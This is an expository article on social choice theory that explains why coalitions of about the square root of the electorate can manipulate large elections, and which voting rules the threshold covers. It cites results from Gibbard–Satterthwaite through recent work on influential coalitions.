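# Coalition size thresholds for manipulating large elections

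## What does it mean for a coalition to manipulate an election?

Coalitional manipulation is a form of strategic voting in which a group of voters misstate their preferences on their ballots and thereby obtain a winner that every member prefers to the one honest ballots would have produced. How large such a group must be is an old question in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a common decision. People long assumed that a few voters have almost no influence in a large electorate. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) recounts that the Marquis de Condorcet, a founder of the field, wrote in 1785 that each voter has very little influence when there are many voters, and that Hegel made much the same remark in 1821. Theorists began to calculate that influence only in the 1970s. Under the simplest assumptions, coalitions start to matter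 at about the square root of the number of voters, which is 1,000 people in an electorate of a million.

### Ballots and rules

An election has n voters and m options. Each voter ranks the options from best to worst, without ties, so there are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings, or six when there are three options. The profile is the list of rankings, one for each voter. A voting rule is a function that takes the ballots and returns a winner.

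A ballot is insincere if it does not report the voter's real preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives the example of the 2000 US presidential election, in which many voters who ranked Ralph Nader first voted for their second choice, typically Al Gore. Theorists call such voting manipulation, but they don't mean it as an accusation.

Plurality, the rule used in most real elections, gives one point to the first choice on each ballot, and the option with the most points wins. Under the Borda rule with m options, a ballot gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for the last. Veto gives a point to every option except the last on each ballot, so the option with the fewest last places wins. In each round of instant-runoff voting, the option with the fewest first places drops out, and each of its ballots passes to the next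 remaining option on that ballot. This continues until one option remains.

These rules can elect different winners from the same ballots. In the encyclopedia's example, 21 voters rank four options: three voters choose the order A, B, C, D, five choose A, C, B, D, seven choose B, D, C, A, and six choose C, B, D, A. Plurality elects A, which 13 of the 21 rank last. Borda and instant-runoff both elect B. But C beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, which makes C the Condorcet winner.

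### What Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved

Could a cleverly designed rule make honesty always the best policy? The philosopher Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that no significant rule can, as long as chance plays no part in it. He did so by way of a more general result about games: only a trivial game can guarantee each player one best strategy, whatever the players happen to want and whatever the others do. Mark Satterthwaite published his own version in 1975. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the combined theorem precisely. Take any rule that always returns a single winner, with three or more options and no restriction on how people may rank them. Then at least one of the following holds:

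- the rule is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins;
- the rule is imposing, meaning that some option can never win, whatever the ballots;
- the rule is open to manipulation, meaning that in some profile some voter does better by misreporting.

Nobody wants a voting rule with a dictator or a candidate who cannot win, so in practice we are left with rules that can be manipulated. The encyclopedia gives an example using the Borda rule. Five voters rank four options, and C wins with 10 points to A's 9. One voter's sincere ranking is A, C, B, D. If that voter instead ranks C last, C falls to 8 points and A wins. When told that voters might do this, Jean-Charles de Borda replied that he had meant his rule only for honest men.

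The theorem holds only under certain conditions. With two options and majority rule, an honest ballot is always best. If every voter's preferences follow a single left-to-right line, no voter can gain by lying when the rule chooses the median voter's favourite. The theorem's biggest limit is that it proves only that at least one profile exists in which a voter can gain by lying. With three options and a million voters there are 6^1,000,000 profiles, and the theorem does not show whether half of them or a vanishing fraction allow this. It also concerns single voters, and a group may succeed where no individual can.

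### One election, several ways to change it

Suppose 100 voters choose among A, B and C by plurality. Of these, 45 rank A first, 35 rank B first, and the other 20 rank C first, B second and A last. If everybody votes sincerely, A wins with 45 votes, which is the result C's supporters like least.

If 11 of those 20 vote for B instead, the count becomes 46 for B, 45 for A and 9 for C. All 11 cast an insincere ballot and prefer the new winner, so this is coalitional manipulation. Ten would only have produced a tie, and no smaller group could have elected B another way, because the 45 who support A want A to win and the 35 who support B already give B all the help that a plurality ballot allows.

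It isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong here, since instant-runoff voting would have elected B from honest ballots and 55 of the 100 voters prefer B to A. Conitzer and Walsh consider this defence of strategic voting but raise several worries about it. One is that voters abandon an option they expect to do badly, when it may be very popular, and the count never reveals the mistake. Another is that well-informed voters cast more effective ballots than everyone else.

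If the voters who switch need not benefit from the change, the number required falls from 11 to six. If six of A's own supporters vote for B, B wins by 41 to 39. This is not manipulation, because those six have made themselves worse off. Six is instead the margin of victory, the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by changing their ballots, whatever their preferences. Xia's *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* gives the margin for plurality as half the gap between the top two candidates. The gap here is 10, so five switches bring a tie and a sixth decides it. A voter who moves from A to B closes the gap by two, since A loses a vote and B gains one, while a voter who moves from C to B closes it by one. Election auditors also use the margin to decide how many paper ballots they must check by hand, because a faulty machine can change votes regardless of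 voters' preferences.

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra study a different problem, bribery, in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* An outsider pays voters to change their ballots so that a chosen candidate wins. As with the margin of victory, the voters' own preferences don't matter, but the outsider has a particular winner in mind. In the example, an outsider who wants B to win must pay six voters, and one who wants C to win must pay 14 (12 from A and two from B), which leaves C with 34 votes and A and B with 33 each.

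Under other rules, whether voters have a motive can make a larger difference. *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* (Pritchard and Wilson, 2009) gives an example of a Borda election with eight voters. Two rank the options A, C, B, two rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A wins with 9 points to B's 8 and C's 7. A single voter with the ranking A, B, C could make B win by voting B, C, A, so the margin of victory is one, but that voter has no reason to do it. The three voters who prefer B to A already rank B first and A last, so they can do no more for B. But they can elect C, which they also prefer to A. If all three move C to the top, C beats A by 10 to 9; if only two do, A and C tie.

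All of these counts come from searching the finished profile for a suitable group. The answer is quite different if the group is chosen beforehand. The chance that 11 voters drawn at random from the 100 plurality voters all support C is about 1 in 840 million.

Procaccia and Rosenschein, in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, fix the coalition in advance. Its members all want the same candidate and know how every honest voter has voted before they cast their own ballots. The election is "closed" if the same candidate wins whatever the coalition does, and "open" otherwise. If the 100 voters above are the honest ones, a coalition of nine faces a closed election because A leads by 10. A coalition of 11 can elect B, and one of 26 could elect C if it preferred. The notation used from here on comes from this setup, with n the number of honest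 voters, k the size of the coalition, and c the ratio k/√n. Some papers count the coalition as part of n, which makes little difference when k is tiny compared with n.

Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2018), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, give the two readings separate probabilities, one that a specific coalition can manipulate the election and one that some coalition can. The first probability never exceeds the second. They also distinguish a coalition's power to change the result from its power to elect any candidate it chooses.

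All these definitions also assume that voters outside the coalition do not change their votes. Pritchard and Wilson point out that they measure only whether manipulation is logically possible, since nobody opposes the manipulators. The manipulation may fail once other voters learn of the plan and react.

### Small and large beside the square root

Theorems about coalition size describe what happens as the number of voters, n, grows. A coalition is "much smaller than √n", written o(√n), if c, its size divided by √n, shrinks towards zero. It is "of the order of √n", or Θ(√n), if c stays between two fixed positive numbers, and "much larger than √n", or ω(√n), if c grows without limit.

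| Honest voters (n) | √n | c for a coalition of 100 people | c for a coalition of √n people | c for a coalition of 1 percent of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

In a town of 10,000 voters, coalitions of 100 people, the square root of the electorate, and 1 percent of the electorate are all the same size. With a million voters, they have 100, 1,000 and 10,000 members. Strictly, "much smaller" describes a trend as the electorate grows, so it doesn't apply to a single election. But a loose reading does little harm with a million voters, where 50 people are far below the square root, about 500 to 3,000 are of its order, and 30,000 are far above it.

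### Impartial culture, and a question from the 1970s

Estimating how often manipulation is possible requires a model of how voters' rankings arise. The standard one is impartial culture, in which each voter independently draws one of the m! possible rankings uniformly at random. Every profile is then equally likely, so the probability that manipulation is possible equals the share of profiles open to manipulation. With three options and a million voters, about 166,667 people will hold each of the six rankings, give or take a few hundred.

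Impartial culture is best seen as a modelling convenience, since nobody thinks real electorates behave this way. Pritchard and Wilson call it somewhat unrealistic but use it because it gives them the most manipulable elections to study. The model favours no option, so only chance separates the candidates and results are close, which makes manipulation easiest. Pritchard and Wilson caution that manipulable elections under a more realistic model might not resemble these.

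The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem looks less final once we consider how likely manipulation is. Soon after the theorem appeared, the economist P. K. Pattanaik argued that if strategic voting is unlikely enough, "one need not be unduly worried about the existence of the possibility as such" (quoted by Xia). Peleg (1979), in *A note on manipulability of large voting schemes*, formalized this idea as asymptotic nonmanipulability and proved that a broad family of rules based on candidates' positions in voters' rankings has this property. Roughly, the chance that a small group can manipulate such a rule falls to zero as the number of voters grows.

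In *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, Baharad and Neeman (2002) calculated how often two of three options finish close enough under Borda for one more voter to reverse their order, which is a precondition for that voter to manipulate. The share of profiles where this happens falls from 22.5 percent with six other voters to 10.1 percent with 30 and 7.9 percent with 50.

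That is reassuring about a single voter, but a party or campaign can recruit more people in a larger electorate, so a result for groups of fixed size does not cover it. Does the risk of manipulation still vanish as the electorate grows if the coalition grows too, and how fast can the coalition grow before the risk returns?

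## Why is the threshold the square root of the electorate?

A coalition can grow almost as fast as √n before the risk of manipulation returns. An election with only two options shows why.

### A million coin tosses

Suppose 1,000,000 honest voters each choose between A and B by tossing a fair coin. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the total is A's lead. This lead is zero on average, but it is almost never exactly zero.

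The typical size of the lead can be found from the average of its square. The square of a sum of n terms is the sum of the n individual squares, each equal to 1 here, plus the products of every voter's term with every other voter's. Those products average out to zero, because the voters toss independently and any two are as likely to disagree as to agree. The average squared lead, or variance, is therefore n, and the standard deviation, which measures how far a result typically falls from the average, is √n. With a million voters, that is 1,000 votes. Mathematicians call this a random walk, because somebody who takes a million steps, each left or right at random, typically ends up about 1,000 steps from the start.

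All k members of a coalition push in the same direction, so their votes add up to k, while the million uncoordinated votes mostly cancel out and add up to only about 1,000. We therefore compare k with √n, not with n.

Ten added voters who all want B can erase a deficit of up to 10 votes, though a deficit of exactly 10 becomes a tie. With an even number of honest voters, the lead is always even, and each small value comes up about 0.08 percent of the time. So B trails by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 votes in about 0.4 percent of all elections, which is 0.8 percent of the elections that B loses. A hundred added voters would erase the deficit in about 8 percent of B's losses. Ten thousand would fail only if A's lead exceeded ten standard deviations, which happens in fewer than one election in 10^22.

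These added voters have influence, but they aren't misreporting anything, since they prefer B and vote for B. With two options under majority rule, nobody gains by misreporting, so an example of successful manipulation needs a third option. Influence, like the margin of victory, is defined without regard to what voters want, so any group that can manipulate an election also has influence over it. Slinko uses this in *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* (2004), where a proof that small groups rarely have influence also proves that they can rarely manipulate. A large group, however, may have plenty of influence and still gain nothing by lying.

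### Burying a rival under Borda

With three options, a Borda ballot gives 2, 1 and 0 points, and the six possible rankings affect A's lead over B as follows.

| Ranking | Points added to A's lead over B | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | +2 | 4 |
| B, A, C | −1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | −2 | 4 |
| C, A, B | +1 | 1 |
| C, B, A | −1 | 1 |

Under impartial culture, all six rankings are equally likely. Their contributions to the gap between A and B average zero and the squares add up to 12, so the variance is 2 per voter. For a million voters, the variance is 2,000,000 and the standard deviation of the gap is about 1,414 points. The typical gap is 1.4 times as large as with the coin tosses, but it still grows with the square root of n.

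Suppose A wins, with B 1,000 points behind and C third. A voter whose real ranking is B, A, C already gives B the full 2 points, but also gives A one point. By voting B, C, A instead, the voter moves that point from A to C, a tactic called burying. Each voter who does this cuts A's lead over B by one point, so 1,000 of them produce a tie and 1,001 elect B. About a sixth of the electorate has the real ranking B, A, C, so plenty of voters could do this.

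But C has also gained 1,001 points. If C was too close behind B, the buriers have elected the option they like least. *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition* (Pritchard and Slinko, 2006) gives an example with six voters. With the labels used here, two voters rank the options B, A, C, and one voter has each of the rankings A, B, C; A, C, B; C, B, A; and C, A, B. A wins with 7 points to B's 6 and C's 5. If both B, A, C voters bury A, then A falls to 5, C rises to 7, and C wins.

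A coalition can avoid this by recruiting some voters who rank the options C, B, A. Each of them can vote B, C, A, which gives B a point and takes one from C. That also cuts A's lead over B by one, but it moves B two points further ahead of C. In the six-voter election, one burier and one such voter are enough, and B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 5. In the election of a million, suppose C was only 400 points behind B. Then 800 buriers and 201 of the C, B, A voters would elect B, and the coalition would still have 1,001 members.

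Pritchard and Wilson prove that in large electorates a third option almost never gets in the way for long. Under impartial culture, the smallest coalition that can manipulate a three-option Borda election is as large as the winner's lead over the runner-up, to within a fixed number of voters, with a probability that tends to 1. Leads are of order √n, while each ranking has about n/6 holders, so the coalition does not run out of suitable recruits. Pritchard and Slinko calculate that the average size is about 0.846√n, or 846 people out of a million. (This is smaller than 1,414 partly because the runner-up is by definition the closest of the winner's two rivals.)

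### Why small coalitions almost always fail

The argument so far assumes that every option is equally popular. For small coalitions, Procaccia and Rosenschein's 2007 theorem needs a much weaker assumption. It covers scoring rules, such as plurality, Borda and veto, in which each place on a ballot earns a fixed number of points and the option with the most points wins. If k is much smaller than √n, the probability that the coalition cannot change the winner tends to 1 as the electorate grows.

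The proof has four steps:

1. Find a gap that is large enough to be safe. Let w be the number of points for a first place. One ballot can change the difference between two options by at most w, by ranking one first and the other last, so k ballots can change it by at most wk. If the honest votes put one option more than wk points ahead of each of the others, the election is closed. This step assumes only that the rule adds up points. For ten people under three-option Borda, wk is 20 points.

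2. Turn this around. An election can be open only if some pair of options finishes within wk points of each other. This counts too many elections, since two options may be close together in last place, but that does no harm when the aim is an upper limit.

3. Work out how often a given pair is that close. The difference between two options is a sum of n contributions, one from each honest voter. Here Procaccia and Rosenschein assume that voters choose independently and that the variance of each voter's contribution is above some fixed positive number d. The central limit theorem then applies: a sum of many independent, bounded contributions approximately follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of this one is at least √(dn). The more voters there are, the wider and lower the curve, and the chance that the difference falls in any particular window of width wk is at most wk/√(dn).

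4. Add up the pairs. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs of options, so the chance of an open election is at most m(m − 1) × wk/√(dn). This step assumes that the number of options stays fixed while n grows. Everything except k/√n is then a constant.

The chance that the coalition has any influence is therefore at most of order k/√n, which shrinks to zero as the electorate grows if k grows more slowly than √n. For a coalition of ten and a million honest voters under three-option Borda, the bound is 6 × 20/1,414, or about 8.5 percent. The actual chance under impartial culture is closer to 1.7 percent. The bound is loose because the proof overestimates the height of the bell curve and counts close finishes between losing options.

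The assumptions in step 3 are weaker than impartial culture in two ways. Each voter may have a different distribution over rankings, and voters may favour some options over others. If the honest voters lean towards A, the bell curve moves sideways but gets no taller, so the limit still holds.

Even one voter whose ballot is certain in advance, such as a partisan who will always rank A first and B last, violates the condition on d as stated. But the argument requires only that the total variance grow in proportion to n, so it would still hold with many partisans as long as enough other voters were undecided.

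The independence assumption is much harder to drop. The products cancelled in the coin-toss example because the tosses were independent. If the same events sway large groups of voters, the typical lead can be far greater than √n.

### Earlier results and a sharper one

Others had reached the square root before 2007. According to Xia, Pazner and Wesley proved in the 1970s that the chance that a single voter can manipulate plurality goes to zero as the electorate grows, and remarked that the same holds for coalitions of n^α voters if α is below 1/2. Peleg covered many more rules, and noted in a footnote that the result extends to any coalition much smaller than √n. But Peleg assumed that all voters draw their rankings from the same distribution, an assumption that Procaccia and Rosenschein do not need for small coalitions.

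In 2004, Slinko added a rate for coalitions that grow with the electorate. Under impartial culture, the share of profiles that a coalition of size k can influence is at most a constant times k/√n. For a coalition of n^α voters, that is a constant times n^(α − 1/2). If α = 1/3, the coalition has 100 members in an electorate of a million and 1,000 members in an electorate of a billion. The bound falls from 0.1 to about 0.03 times the constant, so the risk still vanishes as the coalition grows, but slowly.

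Slinko's proof counts profiles instead of using the central limit theorem. If option A is removed from every ballot, each ballot has m places where A could go back in, so there are m^n ways to restore it. Slinko considers "faithful" scoring rules, in which every place earns a different number of points, as in Borda but not in plurality with three or more options. Under such a rule, moving A up on any ballot increases A's lead over B. So if two of the restored profiles give A the same lead, neither can be reached from the other just by moving A up. A theorem Anderson published in 1969 shows that at most a constant times m^n/√n of the m^n profiles can all be unrelated in this way.

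It follows that no exact value of the lead can occur in more than a constant times 1/√n of all profiles. This matches the coin tosses, where each small lead came up about 0.08 percent of the time with a million voters, or 0.8/√n. A coalition of k can have influence only when the lead takes certain values near zero. The number of such values is proportional to k, so the coalition can have influence in at most a constant times k/√n of all profiles, as before.

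These results are all upper limits, so small coalitions could be even weaker than k/√n suggests. The central limit theorem can't settle this because, as Xia points out, its error is of order 1/√n, which for a handful of voters is as large as the probability we are trying to measure. Before Xia's paper, the best lower limit for a single manipulator under most scoring rules was of order 1/n^67, which is practically zero for any real electorate.

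Xia closed this gap for the common scoring rules and several other rules discussed later. Under impartial culture with three or more options, the chance that some coalition of at most k voters can manipulate is exactly of order k/√n until k reaches about √n. Unlike Procaccia and Rosenschein, Xia does not fix the coalition in advance, so this is the chance that such a coalition exists anywhere in the electorate.

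### Why large coalitions succeed when options are tied

For coalitions much larger than √n, Procaccia and Rosenschein need stronger assumptions. The voters must still be independent, but they must also draw their rankings from the same distribution. At least two options must tie for the highest expected score, where an option's expected score is the average number of points it gets from a randomly drawn ballot. Impartial culture meets this condition because all the options tie. The coalition must also be a vanishing share of the electorate, so k is much larger than √n but much smaller than n.

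Every member ranks the coalition's preferred option first, and the members split evenly over which of the other options to rank last. Suppose 10,000 people do this for B under three-option Borda. B gets 20,000 points from them. Half of them rank A last and half rank C last, so A and C get 5,000 points each, and B gains 15,000 on both. B would then lose only if the honest votes put it more than 15,000 points behind A or C, and the standard deviation of each of those gaps is only 1,414.

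The general proof uses a cautious version of this calculation. When a last place is worth nothing and k is at least m, the option the coalition backs gains at least wk/(2m) points on every rival. The coalition can therefore make any of the leading options win if the honest votes leave those options within wk/(2m) points of one another and ahead of the rest.

Procaccia and Rosenschein use Chernoff bounds to show that the honest votes nearly always leave the two options close enough for the coalition to succeed. These bounds limit how often the average of many independent, identically distributed quantities strays far from its expected value. When two options are tied in expectation, their expected difference is zero, and the coalition fails only if the actual difference is at least a constant times k, or a constant times k/n per voter. The chance of this is at most a constant times e^(−bk²/n),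 where b is another constant that depends on the rule and the number of options. Since k²/n is c², the chance of failure falls very quickly once c is large.

These constants are loose. For three-option Borda with a million honest voters under impartial culture, they guarantee a 99 percent success rate only when the coalition has about 21,500 members, although a coalition of 10,000 almost always succeeds.

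Suppose next that A and B average 1.05 points per ballot and C averages 0.9. With a million voters, C will finish about 150,000 points behind, give or take a couple of thousand. A coalition of 30,000 can shift the difference between two options by at most 60,000 points, so it can decide between A and B but has no realistic chance of electing C. The proof uses the assumption that k is much smaller than n at this step. An expected deficit grows in proportion to n, so a coalition whose share of the electorate shrinks toward zero falls further short of closing it as n grows.

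In general, a coalition of this size can almost always elect any of the options that tie for the highest expected score, and almost never any other. Summaries tend to leave out the restriction to tied options. Mossel and colleagues describe such a coalition as able to elect any candidate, which is right when all the options tie. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) reports that the chance of successful manipulation tends to 1 for "a wide variety of distributions", but this result covers a much narrower range of distributions than the one for small coalitions. If a single option has the highest expected score, even a coalition far larger than √n almost always fails, as long as its share of n tends to zero.

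Procaccia and Rosenschein had a practical reason for wanting both halves of the theorem. Computer scientists had hoped that voting rules could be protected by making a successful manipulation too hard to compute. The theorem suggests that in most large elections there is little to compute, because a simple procedure can usually tell whether a coalition will get its way:

- If k is much smaller than √n, the coalition's favourite wins only if it would have won anyway.
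- If k is much larger than √n but much smaller than n, the favourite can win only if it is among the options with the highest expected score.

When k is of the order of √n, neither half of the theorem applies, and the procedure returns a question mark.

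## Which voting rules does the threshold hold for?

Procaccia and Rosenschein proved their theorem only for scoring rules. Instant-runoff voting is not a scoring rule, because a voter's second choice counts only once the first has been eliminated. Most methods designed to elect Condorcet winners aren't scoring rules either. But the square-root threshold still applies to nearly all of these methods.

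### Rules that compare totals

In 2008, Xia and Vincent Conitzer introduced a much larger class, the generalized scoring rules. Under such a rule, each ballot adds a number to each of several running totals, and the winner depends only on how the totals rank. An ordinary scoring rule keeps one total for each option, while instant-runoff voting with three options needs nine totals.

Suppose that in the 100-voter election from the first section, A's 45 supporters rank B second and B's 35 supporters rank A second.

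| Ballots | First places: A, B, C | If C drops out: A, B | If B drops out: A, C | If A drops out: B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 × A, B, C | 45, 0, 0 | 45, 0 | 45, 0 | 45, 0 |
| 35 × B, A, C | 0, 35, 0 | 0, 35 | 35, 0 | 35, 0 |
| 20 × C, B, A | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20 | 0, 20 | 0, 20 |
| Total | 45, 35, 20 | 45, 55 | 80, 20 | 80, 20 |

C has the fewest first places and drops out, so we use the totals for that case, where B wins 55 to 45. The last four totals aren't used here, but the rule has to include them because nobody knows in advance which option will drop out.

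Mossel and colleagues list many other rules of this kind, including Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head wins, and maximin, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. The best-known exception is a rule by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), which elects the option that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent options on ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Copying every ballot the same number of times can change the winner under this rule, which cannot happen when only the order of the totals matters.

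Xia and Conitzer studied coalitions of about n^p voters in an electorate of n. If p is below 1/2, the chance that such a coalition can manipulate is at most of order n^(p − 1/2), the same rate Slinko found for scoring rules. If p is above 1/2 and the coalition is still a vanishing share of the electorate, it can almost always elect any option that has a real chance of winning. These results assume a fixed number of options, voters who draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, and some technical conditions that the common rules meet under impartial culture.

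Mossel and colleagues explain the result for small coalitions geometrically. With three options, the shares of voters with each of the six possible rankings are the coordinates of a point. Each comparison between two vote totals divides the space of possible points along the flat surface where the totals are equal. Instant-runoff voting has six such surfaces, one for each pair of options in the first round and one for each possible final. The winner can change only when the point crosses a surface.

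Each voter who changes their ballot lowers one share by 1/n and raises another by 1/n, so k voters can move the point by at most 2k/n. Under impartial culture, the honest votes scatter the point around the centre, where all options tie, by a distance of order 1/√n. The chance that it lands within 2k/n of a given surface is then at most of order k/n divided by 1/√n, which is k/√n. Since the number of surfaces doesn't grow with the electorate, the chance that it lands that close to any of them is also at most of order k/√n. For three-option instant-runoff voting, Mossel and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of about 23c, where c = k/√n. For ten voters in a million, that limit is 23 percent, several times the real chance, but it shrinks to zero as c does.

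This argument gives only an upper limit. Xia's proof that the limit has the right order also covers instant-runoff voting, and the upper limit holds for all generalized scoring rules, even if each voter has a different distribution over rankings. Under scoring rules other than veto, manipulation that elects the last-place option is much rarer. Xia showed that the chance that a coalition of at most k voters can do this is of order c^(m − 1) while c is below 1. For 100 voters in a million and three options, that chance is of order 0.01, compared with 0.1 for manipulation in general.

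### Large coalitions need only an anonymous rule

Mossel and colleagues proved that large coalitions succeed under a far wider range of rules. They make four assumptions:

- the number of options stays fixed as the electorate grows;
- the rule is anonymous, so that only the number of ballots of each kind matters;
- voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution, which gives every ranking at least some fixed probability δ;
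- every option wins with at least some fixed probability ε, however large the electorate.

Under these conditions, for any success probability below 1, there is a constant c such that a coalition of c√n voters, chosen in advance, can elect any option it likes with at least that probability.

To see why, pick an option, say B, and count how many ballots somebody would have to change for B to win. Call this number B's distance. It is zero whenever B wins anyway. Since changing one ballot changes the distance by at most one, and voters choose independently, the distance rarely strays from its average by more than a few times √n. (This is McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of the Chernoff bounds.)

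The average distance cannot be much larger than √n either. If it were 10√n, the distance would be zero extremely rarely, but it is zero whenever B wins, which happens with probability at least ε. With three options, a million voters and impartial culture, each option wins about a third of the time, and the proof shows that the average distance is at most 1,340 ballots. Allowing for random variation around that average, at least 99.5 percent of profiles lie within 3,870 ballots of a win for every one of the three options.

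The argument so far, which doesn't use anonymity, shows that some group of 3,870 voters could elect B, but the group might be different in every profile. Under an anonymous rule, it doesn't matter which voters make the change. If B's victory requires 900 ballots to change from A, B, C to B, C, A, any 900 voters with the ranking A, B, C can change them. A coalition with at least 3,870 members holding each of the six rankings can make any change that is needed. Under impartial culture, a coalition of 25,000 has about 4,170 members with each ranking, give or take 60, so it almost always has enough.

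Mossel and colleagues' general formula gives a much larger coalition than this. For a 99 percent success rate in the same election, c is about 658, which means 658,000 of the million voters. The theorem establishes that the coalition size is of order √n, but its constants are not useful for an electorate of this size.

The coalition in this theorem also votes as the plan requires, whatever its members want, so the theorem is about power rather than manipulation. The two differ under veto. Suppose A leads B and B leads C. Voters who rank A last already vote against A. A voter who ranks the options B, A, C can put A last instead of C, but this takes a point from A and gives one to C. If B's score is closer to C's than to A's, C overtakes B before A falls below B. Pritchard and Slinko note that with three options, this condition holds in half of all profiles under impartial culture, and then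 no coalition of any size can manipulate. A coalition of 25,000 could still elect B in nearly all of those profiles if some members voted against their own interests.

Mossel and colleagues describe an anonymous rule under which any single voter, given the other ballots, can make any option win. The options are numbered 1, 2 and 3, and the rule adds up the numbers of all the voters' first choices and divides by three. The remainder determines the winner, with 0 standing for option 3. If the sum is 2,000,000, the remainder is 2 and option 2 wins. If one voter then switches from option 1 to option 2, the sum rises by one and option 3 wins. The winner can change with every ballot, so there is no fixed set of surfaces that most profiles are far from. The rule is impractical, but it shows why the theorem about small coalitions has to assume a generalized scoring rule.

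### When it matters who casts the ballot

An election decided by districts is not anonymous, because the result depends on where each ballot is cast. Suppose a million voters, split into 1,000 equal districts, choose between two options by tossing coins. The option that wins the most districts wins the election. Each voter decides their district's result about 2.5 percent of the time, and each district decides the election about 2.5 percent of the time. So one voter decides about 0.064 percent of elections, compared with 0.08 percent under a direct majority vote. Two levels of majority voting change the constant in the threshold but leave its order at √n.

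Computer scientists have studied whether a more elaborate rule can raise the threshold, because the same question arises when many machines have to agree on a random bit and some may be faulty or hostile. In this model, voters cast a 0 or a 1 at random, and a function turns the n votes into a single 0 or 1. *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (Kahn, Kalai and Linial, 1988) defines the influence of a coalition as the chance that the result is still undecided after everyone else has voted, which is the same as the chance that the election is open in Procaccia and Rosenschein's sense.

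One answer is recursive majority-of-three. Voters form groups of three, and each group decides by majority. Every three groups then combine their decisions the same way, and so on until one decision remains. With 12 levels, there are 3^12 = 531,441 voters. A voter decides the election only if, at every level, the other two votes in the group disagree. This happens half the time at each level, so the probability is 1 in 2^12, or 1 in 4,096, compared with about 1 in 900 under direct majority.

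*Resilient functions* (Ivanov and Viola, 2024) credits Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial with showing that under this rule no coalition has influence greater than its size divided by about n^0.63. In an electorate of 531,441, a coalition of √n voters, or 729 people, therefore has an influence of at most 18 percent, compared with 68 percent under direct majority. The exponent cannot be higher for this rule, because a coalition that holds two votes out of three at every level always wins and has only about n^0.63 members, which is 4,096 here. In an electorate of a million, n^0.63 is about 6,100.

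Recursive majority offers little protection against somebody who sees the ballots before choosing which voters to approach. Three quarters of the time, a group splits two to one and changing one vote reverses its decision. Otherwise the group is unanimous and two votes must change. The average number of votes that must change to reverse the election therefore grows by a factor of at most 1.25 per level. With 12 levels, or about half a million voters, it is below 15, compared with about 290 under direct majority. Fifteen voters chosen before the ballots are seen would have an influence of at most 0.4 percent.

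Miklós Ajtai and Linial built a rule that resists much larger coalitions. It starts from a simpler rule, which divides the voters into teams of around log n members and answers "yes" if at least one team votes yes unanimously. The simpler rule is weak by itself because anyone who controls a whole team can force a yes. Ajtai and Linial therefore divide the voters into teams in many different ways and require at least one unanimous yes team under every division. A coalition that controls a team under one division usually controls none under most of the others. With suitable team sizes, yes and no are almost equally likely, and a coalition needs on the order of n/(log n)² voters to have much influence.

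Kahn and colleagues proved that no rule can do much better than this. If yes and no are equally likely, some voter has an influence of at least a constant times (log n)/n. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) explains that, under any rule where a yes vote never hurts yes, adding this voter to the coalition and having them vote yes raises the chance of a yes by half their influence. (Any other rule is at least as easy for a coalition to sway as some rule of this type.) Repeatedly adding the most influential remaining voter brings the chance of a yes as close to 1 as we like after a number of steps of order n/log n.

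The table gives the size of each formula with every constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2.

| Rule | Order of the coalition | n = 1,000,000 | n = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct majority | √n | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Recursive majority-of-three | n^0.63 | 6,100 | 477,000 |
| Ajtai–Linial construction | n/(log n)² | 2,500 | 1.1 million |
| Kahn–Kalai–Linial limit for any rule | n/log n | 50,000 | 33 million |

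The Ajtai–Linial formula gives a smaller number than recursive majority for a million voters and overtakes it only at around 40 million. The true constants could move that point a long way in either direction. According to Ivanov and Viola, it is a long-standing open problem whether any rule can beat n/(log n)².

A ranked ballot has more than two possible values, and this changes what a coalition can do. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved that when votes can take any number of values and the result is yes or no, such as whether A wins, some coalition of order n/√(log n) can always force one of the two answers, but it may not be able to choose which. In their example, each voter draws a whole number between 0 and n − 1, and a proposal passes only if nobody draws a zero, which happens about 37 percent of the time. A single voter can block the proposal, but a coalition that is a vanishing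 share of the electorate can hardly help it pass, because any outsider might draw a zero. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, lowered the coalition size to order n/log n for rules in which each voter reports a number between 0 and 1 and raising a number never changes the result from yes to no.

So giving up anonymity can raise the threshold well above √n, but never to a fixed share of the electorate.

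### How many people is "order √n"?

In practice, much also depends on the number that multiplies √n. Pritchard and Slinko calculated this multiplier for scoring rules under impartial culture. They define the threshold coalition as the winner's lead over the runner-up divided by the most that one willing voter can take off that lead. On average it is C√n, where

C = E × σ / d.

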